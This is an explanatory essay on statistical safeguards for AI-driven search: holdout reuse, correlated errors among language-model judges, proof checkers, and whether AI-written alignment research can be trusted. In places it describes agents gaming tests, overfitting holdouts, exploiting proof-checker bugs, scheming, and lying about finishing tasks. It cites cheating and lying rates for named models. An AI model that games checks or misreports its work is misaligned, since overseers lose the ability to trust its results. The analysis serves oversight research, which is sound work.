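The guarantee assumes that each participant has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), a participant with several accounts increases the number of examples needed in proportion to the number of accounts. A team of AI agents that share notes could cause the same problem if each agent had its own Ladder. They could avoid it by sharing one Ladder, because their submissions would then count as a single, longer search.

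### One bit at a time

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested a stricter Ladder on AI agents. After each submission, the agent learns only whether the new model beat its previous best. The search stops after 50 submissions or seven improvements, whichever comes first.

The first submission always counts as an improvement, so it has only one possible history. The six improvements after it could fall anywhere among the remaining 49 submissions, which gives about 14 million possible histories by the seventh improvement. Bertran and colleagues divide the 5% chance of error equally among the seven improvements. With 5,000 holdout examples, the margin of error is 2.4 percentage points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh.

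Narrowing the last margin to 2 points would take about 28,000 examples, compared with 475,000 for 50 fresh holdouts. However, the fresh holdouts would give a score for all 50 versions, while the Ladder covers at most seven. The user also has to set both limits before the search, because choosing them afterward to get a narrower margin would invalidate the margin.

The agents, which ran on Claude Opus, trained models for eight tasks that included classifying images and text, modeling language and generating images. On all eight, the final models from agents given one-bit feedback matched or slightly beat those from agents that saw the full scores. On the five classification tasks, the score on the reused holdout differed from the score on separate data by at most 1.9 points. A formula designed for pass/fail data narrowed the margins considerably where accuracy was high. For a model with 94%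 accuracy on CIFAR-10, the last margin shrank from 4.7 points on either side to 2.5 points below and 2.0 above.

These results show that withholding the scores does little harm, but they don't show that it prevents overfitting. The agents that saw full scores didn't overfit noticeably either, perhaps because they had at least 5,000 examples and made at most several hundred submissions. In these experiments, the main benefit of one-bit feedback was a valid margin of error.

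### Passing a strategy through a short prompt

Bertran and colleagues also limited how much information left the search. One agent searched with full scores, and another summarized the first agent's best strategy in a prompt of 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). A fresh agent then built a model from the prompt and the training data. It had no access to the holdout or to the first agent's code or notes, so information from the holdout could reach the new model only through the prompt.

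The searches produced 41 successive improvements. For 38 of them, the fresh agent's model came within 5% of the original score at both prompt lengths. The three failures were on image classification. In one language-modeling search, the strategy could be compressed to 16 tokens but not to 8, which left no room for details such as the batch size. Agents given an empty prompt did only about as well as the first attempt in the original search, so the prompts conveyed real information.

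The formal guarantee for such prompts is weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token limit allows so many possible messages that the margin is about 20 percentage points with 5,000 examples. Most of those messages are gibberish that no agent would write, so actual prompts carry much less information than the limit allows, but nobody has yet measured how much in a way that would give a valid margin. The guarantee also covers only the fresh agent's model. If the original model performs equally well, that is evidence that it didn't overfit, but it doesn't bound the original's error.

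If short prompts can't contain much information about the holdout, gains from overfitting should disappear after compression. To test this, Bertran and colleagues let agents see the holdout examples and told them to maximize their score on those examples by any means. For some tasks they also made the holdout smaller or added wrong labels. The agents trained on the holdout. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the holdout score was more than 10% better than the score on separate data.

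The researchers then gave fresh agents 128-token prompts and flagged a checkpoint if the new model fell more than 5% short of the original's holdout score. This flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and 6 of the other 64, for a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 91%.

This was an easy test, because training on the holdout produces large gaps. A search that gained 2 points from lucky scores would fall within the 5% tolerance. Overfitted checkpoints were also unusually common. If only one checkpoint in 20 were overfitted and the error rates stayed the same, about 36% of the flags would be correct, by Bayes' rule. A failure to reproduce can also simply mean that the prompt left out something important.

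### REUSE

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the counting argument to agents that repeatedly modify themselves, for example by rewriting their own prompts or tools. It presents REUSE, a method for deciding when a modified version should replace the current one, which the paper calls a promotion. REUSE controls the familywise error rate, which here is the probability of making even one false promotion in the whole search.

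In each round, the agent proposes K candidates using its own development data and the earlier promotion decisions. REUSE compares each candidate with the current version using a *paired sign test*. It runs both on the same n holdout tasks, discards the tasks where both succeed or both fail, and counts the candidate's wins and losses on the rest. If the candidate is no better than the current version, it has at most a 50% chance of winning each remaining task. The p-value is therefore the chance of getting at least as many heads as the candidate had wins, flipping a fair coin once for each remaining task.

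If any candidates pass the test, REUSE promotes the one with the largest measured gain. The agent learns only which candidate won, or that none did. It never sees the scores or the results for individual tasks.

The significance level depends on how many histories could have led to the current round. In this method, p is the number of earlier promotions, not the base rate. By round t, those p promotions could have happened in any of C(t−1, p) sets of rounds, where C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose p rounds from t − 1. Each promotion could have gone to any of K candidates, so there are C(t−1, p) × K^p possible histories, each leading to K new candidates. REUSE gives each comparison an error budget of

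δ = α × w × v / (C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1))

The weights w = 1/(t(t+1)) and v = 1/((p+1)(p+2)) divide the total error rate α among rounds t and promotion counts p. Each weight sums to at most 1 over all its possible values, so the budgets for every comparison in every possible history sum to at most α.

For example, if α = 5% and K = 8, then in round 10 after two promotions, w is 1/110, v is 1/12, there are 36 ways to place the two promotions, and K^(p+1) is 512. The budget δ is 0.05/(110 × 12 × 36 × 512), or about 2 × 10⁻⁹. By default, half of it goes to the sign test and half to a lower bound on the size of the gain.

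Such a small budget makes small improvements hard to detect. Suppose there are 2,000 holdout tasks and the two versions get different results on 200 of them. An ordinary test at the 5% level would promote a candidate that won 113 of the 200, a measured gain of 1.3 percentage points. In round 10, REUSE requires 143 wins, a gain of 4.3 points.

Sun and colleagues approximate the smallest true gain that REUSE can reliably detect as √(2d × ln(2/δ)/n), where d is the share of tasks on which the two versions get different results. The next table uses d = 10%.

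| Round | Earlier promotions | Error budget δ | Detectable gain, n = 2,000 | Detectable gain, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.002 | 2.7 points | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 200 | 5 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 7.2 points | 3.2 points |

The budget shrinks by a factor of more than 10¹⁹ between the first row and the last, but the smallest detectable gain less than triples, because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. Even this increase is a problem for long searches, where improvements usually get smaller as the requirement gets stricter.

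Much of this strictness seems unavoidable. Sun and colleagues prove that for a broad class of similar rules, an agent can force a false promotion if the threshold rises much more slowly than this as the number of promotions grows. The agent in the proof adds useless features to its candidates and uses the promotion decisions to learn which ones happen to score well on the holdout. It then combines those features into one candidate with no real advantage, much like the majority vote over random guesses. The proof uses scores with more than two values, so it doesn't strictly apply to REUSE's pass/fail test.

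### Testing REUSE

The experiment used a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to improve a program that predicts forest type from map data. Each search lasted 200 rounds with up to eight candidates per round. Sun and colleagues ran 30 searches with 2,000 holdout examples and 30 with 10,000. They counted a promotion as false if the new version did no better than the old one on 50,000 other examples.

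These are the results for four of the eight methods with 2,000 holdout examples. The gain is the average improvement in true accuracy by the end of a search.

| Promotion rule | False promotions | Final gain |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score in each round | 75 of 390 | 7.0 points |
| Separate test of each candidate at 5% | 4 of 193 | 6.5 points |
| Bonferroni correction for 1,600 candidates | 0 of 38 | 2.4 points |
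| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.0 points |

The worst rule, which built new candidates from the four highest-scoring versions so far, made 89 false promotions out of 429, or 20.7%. REUSE made no false promotions in either setting, and with 10,000 examples it made 177 promotions.

The false promotions did little lasting harm here, since the rule that always took the highest score ended up as good as REUSE. Most of them brought no improvement or a small loss, and the real gains were larger. They would matter more if each promotion were expensive or hard to reverse, or if the user needed to know which changes had worked.

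The Bonferroni correction also prevented false promotions, although its guarantee doesn't cover adaptive candidates. With 2,000 examples, REUSE achieved much larger gains than Bonferroni, probably mostly because it screened changes on other data and saved the holdout for large improvements. In the main experiment, it let the agent combine several changes on its 20,000 development examples before submitting the result, so it used the holdout only about four times per search. REUSE's error budget apparently didn't cause the larger gains. When Sun and colleagues ran a version of REUSE that used the holdout in every round, it averaged 1.0 promotion per search, compared with 1.3 for Bonferroni. With 10,000 examples, the averages were 3.3 and 6.5.

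The holdout test still helped when the screening was poor. In ten searches with only 500 development examples and a lower bar for submission, REUSE rejected all nine candidates that were no better than the current version, and all 47 of its promotions were real improvements. Promoting every submitted candidate without the test led to six false promotions.

REUSE can also guarantee a minimum total gain by comparing the final version directly with the original. With 2,000 examples, the guaranteed gain averaged 3.1 points and the true gain was 7.0. With 10,000 examples, the figures were 5.3 and 7.2. Adding up a separate lower bound for each promotion guaranteed only 0.9 and 2.7 points, because each bound subtracts its own margin of error.

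### What the guarantees assume

All these methods assume that the holdout is a random sample of the tasks the system will face. Their margins account for random sampling error but not for a change in the tasks. Even the careful rebuilding of ImageNet's test set probably made the images slightly harder. The tasks also need to be independent. If 2,000 software tasks come from 20 projects, and a change tends to help or hurt a whole project at once, they may provide little more evidence than 20 independent tasks.

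The search must also receive no information about the holdout beyond the feedback that the method counts. A language model may have seen the holdout during its original training. Bertran and colleagues banned pretrained models on tasks where this was a particular risk, but they concede that only data collected after the model's training would address the concern directly. A developer who reads the hidden scores and then rewrites the agent's instructions also gives the agent information that the method hasn't counted.

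REUSE's guarantee requires that the starting version not depend on the holdout, so reusing a holdout from an earlier project can break the guarantee before the search begins. Public benchmarks rarely meet this requirement because developers have often chosen today's models and tools partly for their scores on them.

Finally, the guarantees apply only to what the holdout measures. Suppose a coding agent passes the tests on 60% of tasks, and all of those fixes are correct. A modified version passes the tests on 70% of tasks, but often without fixing the bug, so it is correct on only 55%. With 10,000 holdout tasks scored by the same kind of tests, REUSE would almost certainly promote the modified version. The guarantee would hold because the new version's pass rate is higher, and a larger holdout would make the promotion more certain.

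Restricting the feedback doesn't prevent this either. The agent can discover the trick on its own development tasks, where it sees every result, and the trick then works on the holdout because its tests have the same weakness. The holdout needs a stricter standard, such as expert review, that doesn't share the weakness.

Such a standard is easier to reuse for some tasks than others. In image classification, an expert can label each picture once, and those labels can be used to score every later model. But each candidate writes new patches or proofs, so testing one more on 2,000 holdout tasks could take up to 2,000 new reviews. Reusing the holdout then saves the work of collecting tasks, but not of judging the answers.

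## What do additional judges buy when their mistakes are shared?

Adding more automatic judges is a cheaper way to catch a judge's mistakes than expert review. Suppose three judges each pass 5% of bad candidates, and their mistakes are independent. If a candidate needs approval from all three, only 0.05³, or 0.0125%, of bad candidates get through. The panel also rejects more good candidates than a single judge would. If each judge approves 80% of good candidates, again independently, all three approve only 51%.

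Now suppose that 2% of bad candidates fool every judge, perhaps because all the judges misread the task in the same way. Each judge still passes 5% of bad candidates overall, so each of the other bad candidates has about a 3.1% chance of fooling any given judge. The three judges together pass 2.003% of bad candidates, about 160 times the rate if their mistakes were independent. Adding more judges cannot bring the rate below 2%.

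The table uses the coding agent's base rate of 5%.

| Judges who must all approve | Bad candidates passed, independent errors | Bad candidates passed, 2% shared | Good candidates passed | Precision, independent errors | Precision, 2% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 80% | 46% | 46% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.09% | 64% | 93% | 62% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 2.003% | 51% | 99.5% | 57% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 2.000% | 33% | over 99.99% | 46% |
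| 10 | almost none | 2.000% | 11% | over 99.99% | 22% |

With shared errors, precision peaks at two judges. Each judge after the second removes almost no bad candidates but rejects a fifth of the remaining good ones, so precision is lower with ten judges than with one. Precision falls because the judges reject good candidates independently. If they all rejected the same good candidates, it would level off at 68%.

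### Measuring shared errors

For two judges, the correlation between their mistakes determines how often both pass the same bad candidate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If the judges have false-positive rates f₁ and f₂, and their errors on bad candidates have correlation ρ, both approve a bad candidate with probability

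f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂))

In the example, ρ is 0.39. Independent errors would contribute 0.25%, and the correlation adds 1.84 percentage points. The total cannot exceed the lower of the two judges' false-positive rates.

Choosing a more accurate second judge can help more than choosing one whose errors are less correlated with the first judge's. Suppose both judges have a false-positive rate of 10% and the correlation between their errors on bad candidates, ρ, is 0.36. Both judges then approve 4.2% of bad candidates. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%, while halving one judge's false-positive rate and keeping ρ at 0.36 reduces it to 2.9%.

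Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern when pairs of 15 open-weight models judged the same true and false claims. They used simple classifiers called probes to read some verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so having a different developer is a poor guide to whether a second judge will help.

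When the models gave their verdicts as text, up to 37% of the claims that both accepted were false. Comparing verdicts on opposite claims can reveal some of these errors without labels. If both models accept that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72, they share at least one mistake. This check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. It would also be hard to apply to software patches, which have no natural opposite.

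### Panels of more than two

For larger panels, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often every judge fails at once. Three judges with the false-positive rates and correlations of the opening example could all pass the same bad candidate anywhere from 0% to 2.09% of the time. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that this ambiguity exists in general for three or more models. How often all the models fail together limits how accurate any vote can be, because a vote can't choose a correct answer that no model gave.

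Chen measured this rate for 67 models answering questions, not judging other models' work. All 67 gave wrong answers to 17 of 330 problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The true rate is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, and a few of them could reflect errors in the answer key or the automatic grading.

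*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99% for independent judges. The panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, and the best single judge's was 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel.

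People disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But Kohli found a similar loss of independence on a different task, in which judges chose the better of two responses.

A common summary of such results is the *effective number* of judges. For k judges with an average correlation ρ between their errors, it is k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten other judges were equivalent to about 3.5.

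The effective number of judges measures how much averaging their votes reduces noise, but it can badly understate the risk that they all approve a bad candidate. With the opening example's correlation, ten judges reduce noise as much as 2.2 independent ones. If each judge passes 5% of bad candidates, 2.2 independent judges would jointly pass about 0.13% (5% raised to the power 2.2), but the ten correlated judges jointly pass 2%.

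It is safer to treat the whole panel as a single judge and measure its false-positive rate on known-bad candidates. If the panel rejects all 100 known-bad candidates in a test, we can be 95% confident only that its false-positive rate is below about 3%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, it would have to reject about 3,000 without approving any. Even with a panel, we still need labels from a stricter standard to identify the bad candidates.

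### When the judge shares the generator's mistakes

A language model is likely to approve a generator's wrong answer if it would have given the same answer itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models from one leaderboard on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

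Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models from different developers. Kim and colleagues then used some models' answers as the answer key for grading others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same bias in judges that read free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as a judge, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after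 the researchers adjusted for accuracy. They also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable.

Both studies used models that are now old. If the trend has continued, replacing a judge with a newer model may reduce the judge's errors but increase the share that the generator also makes.

### When a majority vote lowers precision

A panel that decides by majority avoids rejecting good work because of a single dissenting judge, but it can also approve more bad candidates than one judge would. Iyengar gives an exact condition for when this lowers precision. Let T₁ and F₁ be the chances that a single verdict approves a good and a bad candidate, and let Tₖ and Fₖ be the same chances for a majority of k verdicts, with k odd. The odds that an approved candidate is good are p/(1 − p) times Tₖ/Fₖ, so the majority has lower precision than a single verdict exactly when

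Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁

False approvals must therefore grow by a larger factor than true ones. Precision is also the highest success rate an agent can reach by resampling until approval, so extra verdicts also lower this maximum under this condition.

A majority vote amplifies the more likely verdict on each candidate. If a candidate has a 75% chance of approval on each independent verdict, a large enough vote almost always approves it, and if the chance is 25%, the vote almost always rejects it. When the judge's error is purely systematic, each candidate always passes or always fails, so repeated verdicts change nothing.

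In Iyengar's example, 40% of answers are correct. Of the correct answers, 90% always pass and the rest never do. Of the wrong answers, 60% have a 75% chance of passing each time, and 40% have a 5% chance. A single verdict passes 47% of wrong answers on average, while a vote over very many verdicts passes 60%, because it passes every wrong answer that has a 75% chance. The vote passes no more correct answers than a single verdict does, so precision falls from 56% to 50%. If every correct answer instead had a 60% chance of passing each time, a large vote would pass all of them, and precision would rise from 46% to 53% despite the extra false approvals.

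Both outcomes occur with real judges. Iyengar analyzed eight language models' verdicts on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, comparing the verdict of one randomly chosen judge with the majority verdict from nine random draws.

| | MATH-500 | GPQA (difficult science questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wrong answers passed | up 5.2% | down 25% |
| Change in correct answers passed | up 2.6% | up 7% |
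| Share of questions where precision fell | 61% | at most 14% |
| Average precision, one verdict | 71.8% | 56.9% |
| Average precision, majority of nine | 71.7% | 63.8% |

On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers received approval from at least six of the eight judges, so even a rule requiring six approvals would let them through. If the judges had erred independently at the same average rate, only about 15% would have received that many approvals. The majority vote left the system's success rate almost unchanged.

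On GPQA, the vote helped because it rejected many wrong answers that one judge would have passed. With 64 answers per question, the success rate rose by 4.8 percentage points. A forecast that applied the judges' average error rates to every question predicted a gain of 10.0 points, which was too high because the judges' accuracy varied with the difficulty of the question.

### Accumulating evidence from checks

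Some checks have a known limit on how often they can pass a false claim, whatever argument the generator offers. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses these limits to decide when a reviewer has checked enough. The reviewer starts with an evidence value of 1. If a check passes a false claim with probability at most q, each pass multiplies the value by 1/q. The reviewer rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it once the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable chance of accepting a false claim.

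For example, suppose an agent claims that multiplying two large matrices A and B gives C. Freivalds' check draws a random vector r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes about three million steps, compared with about a billion multiplications for the full product by the usual method. If C is wrong, each check has at least a 50% chance of detecting the error. Each check that C passes therefore at least doubles the evidence that C is right, and five passed checks multiply it by at least 32, which is enough for a δ of 5%.

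The evidence value is an e-value, so the guarantee holds even if the agent learns from every earlier check. If the claim is false and the value is M, the next check changes it to M/q with probability at most q, and to zero otherwise. Its average after that check is therefore at most M whatever the agent does, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ.

This requires q to hold for each check given everything that happened before. Judges that seem independent can fail this requirement. In the opening example, 40% of the bad candidates that pass one judge are among those that fool every judge. A second approval therefore multiplies the evidence by only 2.4 instead of 20, and the combined factor never exceeds 50, however many judges approve. These figures also assume the usual mix of bad candidates. If an agent had learned to produce only candidates that fool every judge, the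 only safe value of q would be 1, and approvals would add no evidence.

A valid bound has to come from the structure of the task. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule that must meet a fixed list of requirements. If a schedule violates at least a tenth of them, a reviewer who checks one at random will catch it at least 10% of the time, so 29 passes are enough for a δ of 5%. If the schedule might violate only one of 20 requirements, reaching the same δ by random draws would take 59 passes, so the reviewer should just check all 20. A reviewer can also pursue suspicious details between random checks, as long as only the random ones count as evidence.

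Each guarantee covers one fixed claim, and a revised claim starts a new review. For N claims, a Bonferroni correction at 5% sets δ to 0.05/N for each claim. With Freivalds' check, this raises the number of passes per claim from five for a single claim to 25 for a million claims. The correction works even in an adaptive search, because each review uses new random vectors that the agent could not have known when it made the claim.

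When humans review claims, each additional check is another chance to reject a correct claim by mistake. If a reviewer carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, a correct claim will survive five checks at least 90% of the time, but 25 checks lower that minimum to 60%. Software can usually run the matrix check without such mistakes.

Language-model judges have no guaranteed bound on q. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one model challenged another's answers to hard questions. Answers that the challenger accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

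### Proof checkers

A proof assistant is close to the ideal judge. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, a small program called the *kernel* verifies every step. A false statement has no valid proof, so the false-positive rate is zero unless the software or the underlying logic has a flaw. An agent can try a million proofs and submit the first that passes, without correcting for the number of attempts or using a fresh holdout.

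In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct within a day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody had to read all 17 million lines, and the number of failed attempts before the final proof did not affect its reliability.

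Bugs in the kernel are the main exception. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that AI agents have become very effective at finding them. Once an agent knows how to trigger a bug, a kernel that accepts one false proof in a trillion random attempts could accept a false proof every time. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not yet seen an agent try this without explicit instructions.

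Lean's developers responded by adding checkers that are unlikely to share bugs. One, con-leche, has a formal proof that its checking method is consistent, assuming that set theory is. Another, con-ron, implements the same method in the programming language Rust, so a bug in Lean's compiler would probably not affect both. For the Riemann proof, several checkers written in different languages agreed. Their agreement is much stronger evidence than agreement among language models, because the developers know which components the checkers share and have deliberately varied the others.

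Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. This check is necessary because a proof that adds an axiom assuming the result can be formally valid but worthless.

### Proving the wrong statement

A proof checker doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be an ordered list, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Every proof checker would accept a proof of this, because the mistake is in the specification.

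In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many accompanied by Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on interpreting such code, warns that AI-generated Lean proofs need further tests. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon, the post estimates that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main results, so these were not false approvals by Lean, but a reader who took "checked in Lean" to cover the whole paper would still have been wrong.

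Search makes this problem worse if the agent can write the statement as well as the proof. Suppose 2% of its formal statements are much easier than intended. If it proves 90% of those but only 1% of the faithful ones, about 65% of its accepted proofs prove the wrong thing. The search selects for faulty statements because they are easier to prove, even though the checker makes no mistakes.

The Riemann proof avoided this risk because the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, where experts had examined it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the Mathlib statement exactly. Experts need to examine a fixed statement only once, however many proofs an agent tries. If a system proposes a new theorem or software specification each time, reviewers must check every one, and their false approvals again accumulate as the search widens.

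## What follows for AI-produced safety research and for models retrained until they pass?

A proof checker needs a formal statement, and nobody has one for "this AI system is safe to release". So developers have to rely on weaker judges for that decision, and a false approval could put a dangerous model into use. This could happen when AI agents write the safety research that people rely on, or when developers retrain a model until it passes a test of its behavior. In both cases, the risk depends heavily on whether the judge's verdicts only filter the candidates or also shape them.

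### Safety research by AI agents

AI companies hope to have AI agents do more of their alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In one version of the plan, each generation of agents helps human researchers estimate the probability that the next is *scheming*, or pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy the new generation.

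Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that developers could follow this plan and release a dangerous model they believe is safe, even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming.

Their argument starts from tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge. One such task is deciding what an experiment reveals about a future model. Developers can't put an advanced model where it could do serious harm to see whether it does, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge how far the results carry over.

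The errors that reviewers miss will mostly be of the kinds they are worst at catching. Suppose agents write 1,000 flawed papers, 900 with an obvious flaw and 100 with a subtle one. If reviewers catch 99% of the obvious flaws and 20% of the subtle ones, 9 papers with obvious flaws and 80 with subtle ones get through. Subtle flaws therefore make up 10% of the errors before review and about 90% afterward.

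The same filtering happens with human authors. Training agents on the reviewers' verdicts adds a danger, because it rewards them for replacing obvious flaws with subtle ones. If all 1,000 papers had subtle flaws, the reviewers would approve 800 instead of 89.

Bowkis and colleagues give several other reasons to expect that agents' errors will be harder for reviewers to spot than human ones. An agent might make mistakes no person would, such as putting the word "scheming" in the name of a test file that the tested model can read. It might use arguments that people can't follow. It can also produce so much work that reviewers have to rush.

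The next premise is about combining the evidence. Agents often share weights and training data, so their papers may contain the same mistakes, as judges' verdicts do. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new agent isn't scheming, but all ten rely on the same unproven theory of how models behave.

Suppose the chance of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers. If the agent isn't scheming, every paper will be reassuring. If it is, each paper has a 50% chance of being reassuring. Ten independent reassuring papers would lower the chance of scheming to 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the papers' shared theory is wrong, and that if it is, all ten will be reassuring whether or not the agent is scheming. Then the chance of scheming is still 9% after ten reassuring papers, and more papers based on the same theory could hardly lower it further.

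One objection is that people will learn to give AI-written research less weight. The main harm would then be wasted effort, since a million AI-written papers might have no more influence than a few thousand human-written ones. Giving all the papers less weight would probably reduce overconfidence, but it wouldn't correct a mistake they share. A skeptic who counted the ten papers as five would put the chance of scheming at 3%, still only a third of the correct figure.

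The last premise is that alignment research lacks safe feedback. Physicists believed for decades that light travels through a medium called the ether, until experiments and a better theory corrected them. An overly optimistic safety assessment, however, could lead developers to release a misaligned model before anyone finds the error.

This premise is only partly true of current models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving staff limited access to a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the pre-release evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and improved the model's alignment and monitoring before restoring limited access. This kind of correction works while failures are visible and the damage is small, but Bowkis and colleagues are worried about models that meet neither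 condition.

The claim that AI-written safety research will contain more undetected errors than human work is a prediction. Its proponents have little direct evidence on how often reviewers would miss serious errors. They cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 lied 29% of the time about finishing, but they add that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

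They see two ways to train agents for these tasks, both with unsolved problems. Developers could train agents on similar tasks with known answers and hope the skill carries over, but checking whether it did requires judging their work on the original tasks. Or they could break a hard judgment into easier ones, an approach called *scalable oversight*. Someone still has to combine the easier judgments, and existing methods for doing so don't handle correlated errors well.

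They also propose an experiment in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of papers and another team looks for the errors with AI help. This would directly measure the reviewers' false-positive rate, at least for planted errors.

### Is a good proposal easier to recognize than to write?

The case for delegating alignment research to AI agents often rests on the idea that checking a proposal is easier than producing one. If so, reviewers can tolerate rejecting some good proposals, because the agents can always write more. If reviewers approve only 10% of good proposals instead of 80%, the agents need eight times as many attempts to get a good one approved, which only takes more compute.

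The argument works only if reviewers approve almost no bad proposals. Suppose 1% of proposals are good and reviewers approve 10% of those. If they also approve 1% of bad proposals, only 9% of approvals are good, however many proposals the agents write. For 95% of approvals to be good, reviewers could approve at most about one in every 19,000 bad proposals.

Some supporters of delegation accept that precision is the weak point and doubt that unaided reviewers could reject every bad proposal. They hope AI assistants will help reviewers find problems they would otherwise miss, which is plausible if the assistants don't share the flaws of the agents that wrote the proposals.

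Skeptics also make a counting argument. Only a tiny fraction of the ten-page documents that would convince a reviewer can be correct, because correctness is a demanding extra condition. An agent that picked a convincing document at random would therefore almost certainly pick a wrong one. But the same count applies to documents by human researchers, who don't pick at random and are right far more often than random picks would be. The count gives the base rate only for a generator that aims only to convince the reviewer. This is a good reason not to train agents purely on approval, but it doesn't show that reviewers can't recognize good work.

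The answer may also depend on how long the review lasts. Fooling someone who has an hour is probably easier than solving the problem, but fooling well-informed critics may be harder than doing honest work if they have months to look for flaws.

Cryptography suggests that learning to evaluate designs can take more work than producing them. Cryptographers spent decades discovering the kinds of attack a cipher has to resist. Once they knew, designing a standard cipher such as AES took much less effort. They still have no proof that AES is secure. Alignment researchers have had less time to learn what can go wrong, and most of their proposals are less precise than a cipher.

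### How well current judges do

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well twelve language models spot flawed research plans. The plans came from 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and included each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments but not its results. Conference reviewers had rated the methods of 641 papers as sound and 458 as weak.

With a standard prompt, the models approved 91.8% of the sound plans and 74.0% of the weak ones on average. When they were told to assume a plan was weak unless it was clearly strong, approvals fell to 36.2% of the sound plans and 19.9% of the weak ones. GPT-5.4 approved nothing under this stricter prompt.

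The last column of the next table applies Bayes' rule to a research agent that produces sound plans 5% of the time.

| Judge and prompt | Weak plans approved | Sound plans approved | Precision at a 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, standard | 74.0% | 91.8% | 6% |
| Average of 12 models, strict | 19.9% | 36.2% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 35.4% | 74.6% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 27.8% | 66.4% | 11% |
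| Qwen3.5-122B, strict | 4.4% | 16.8% | 17% |

At that base rate, the average judge with the standard prompt is barely better than no judge. The strict prompt helps a little, but it mostly makes the judges reject more candidates, both good and bad.

The conference reviewers had seen the full papers, so some of their low ratings may reflect disappointing results that the models couldn't see. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the plans without the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the plans these researchers labeled weak. Only one researcher judged each plan, and the benchmark doesn't measure how well people would do at the same task. The models tested are no longer the best available, although in one model family, larger versions approved more weak plans than smaller ones.

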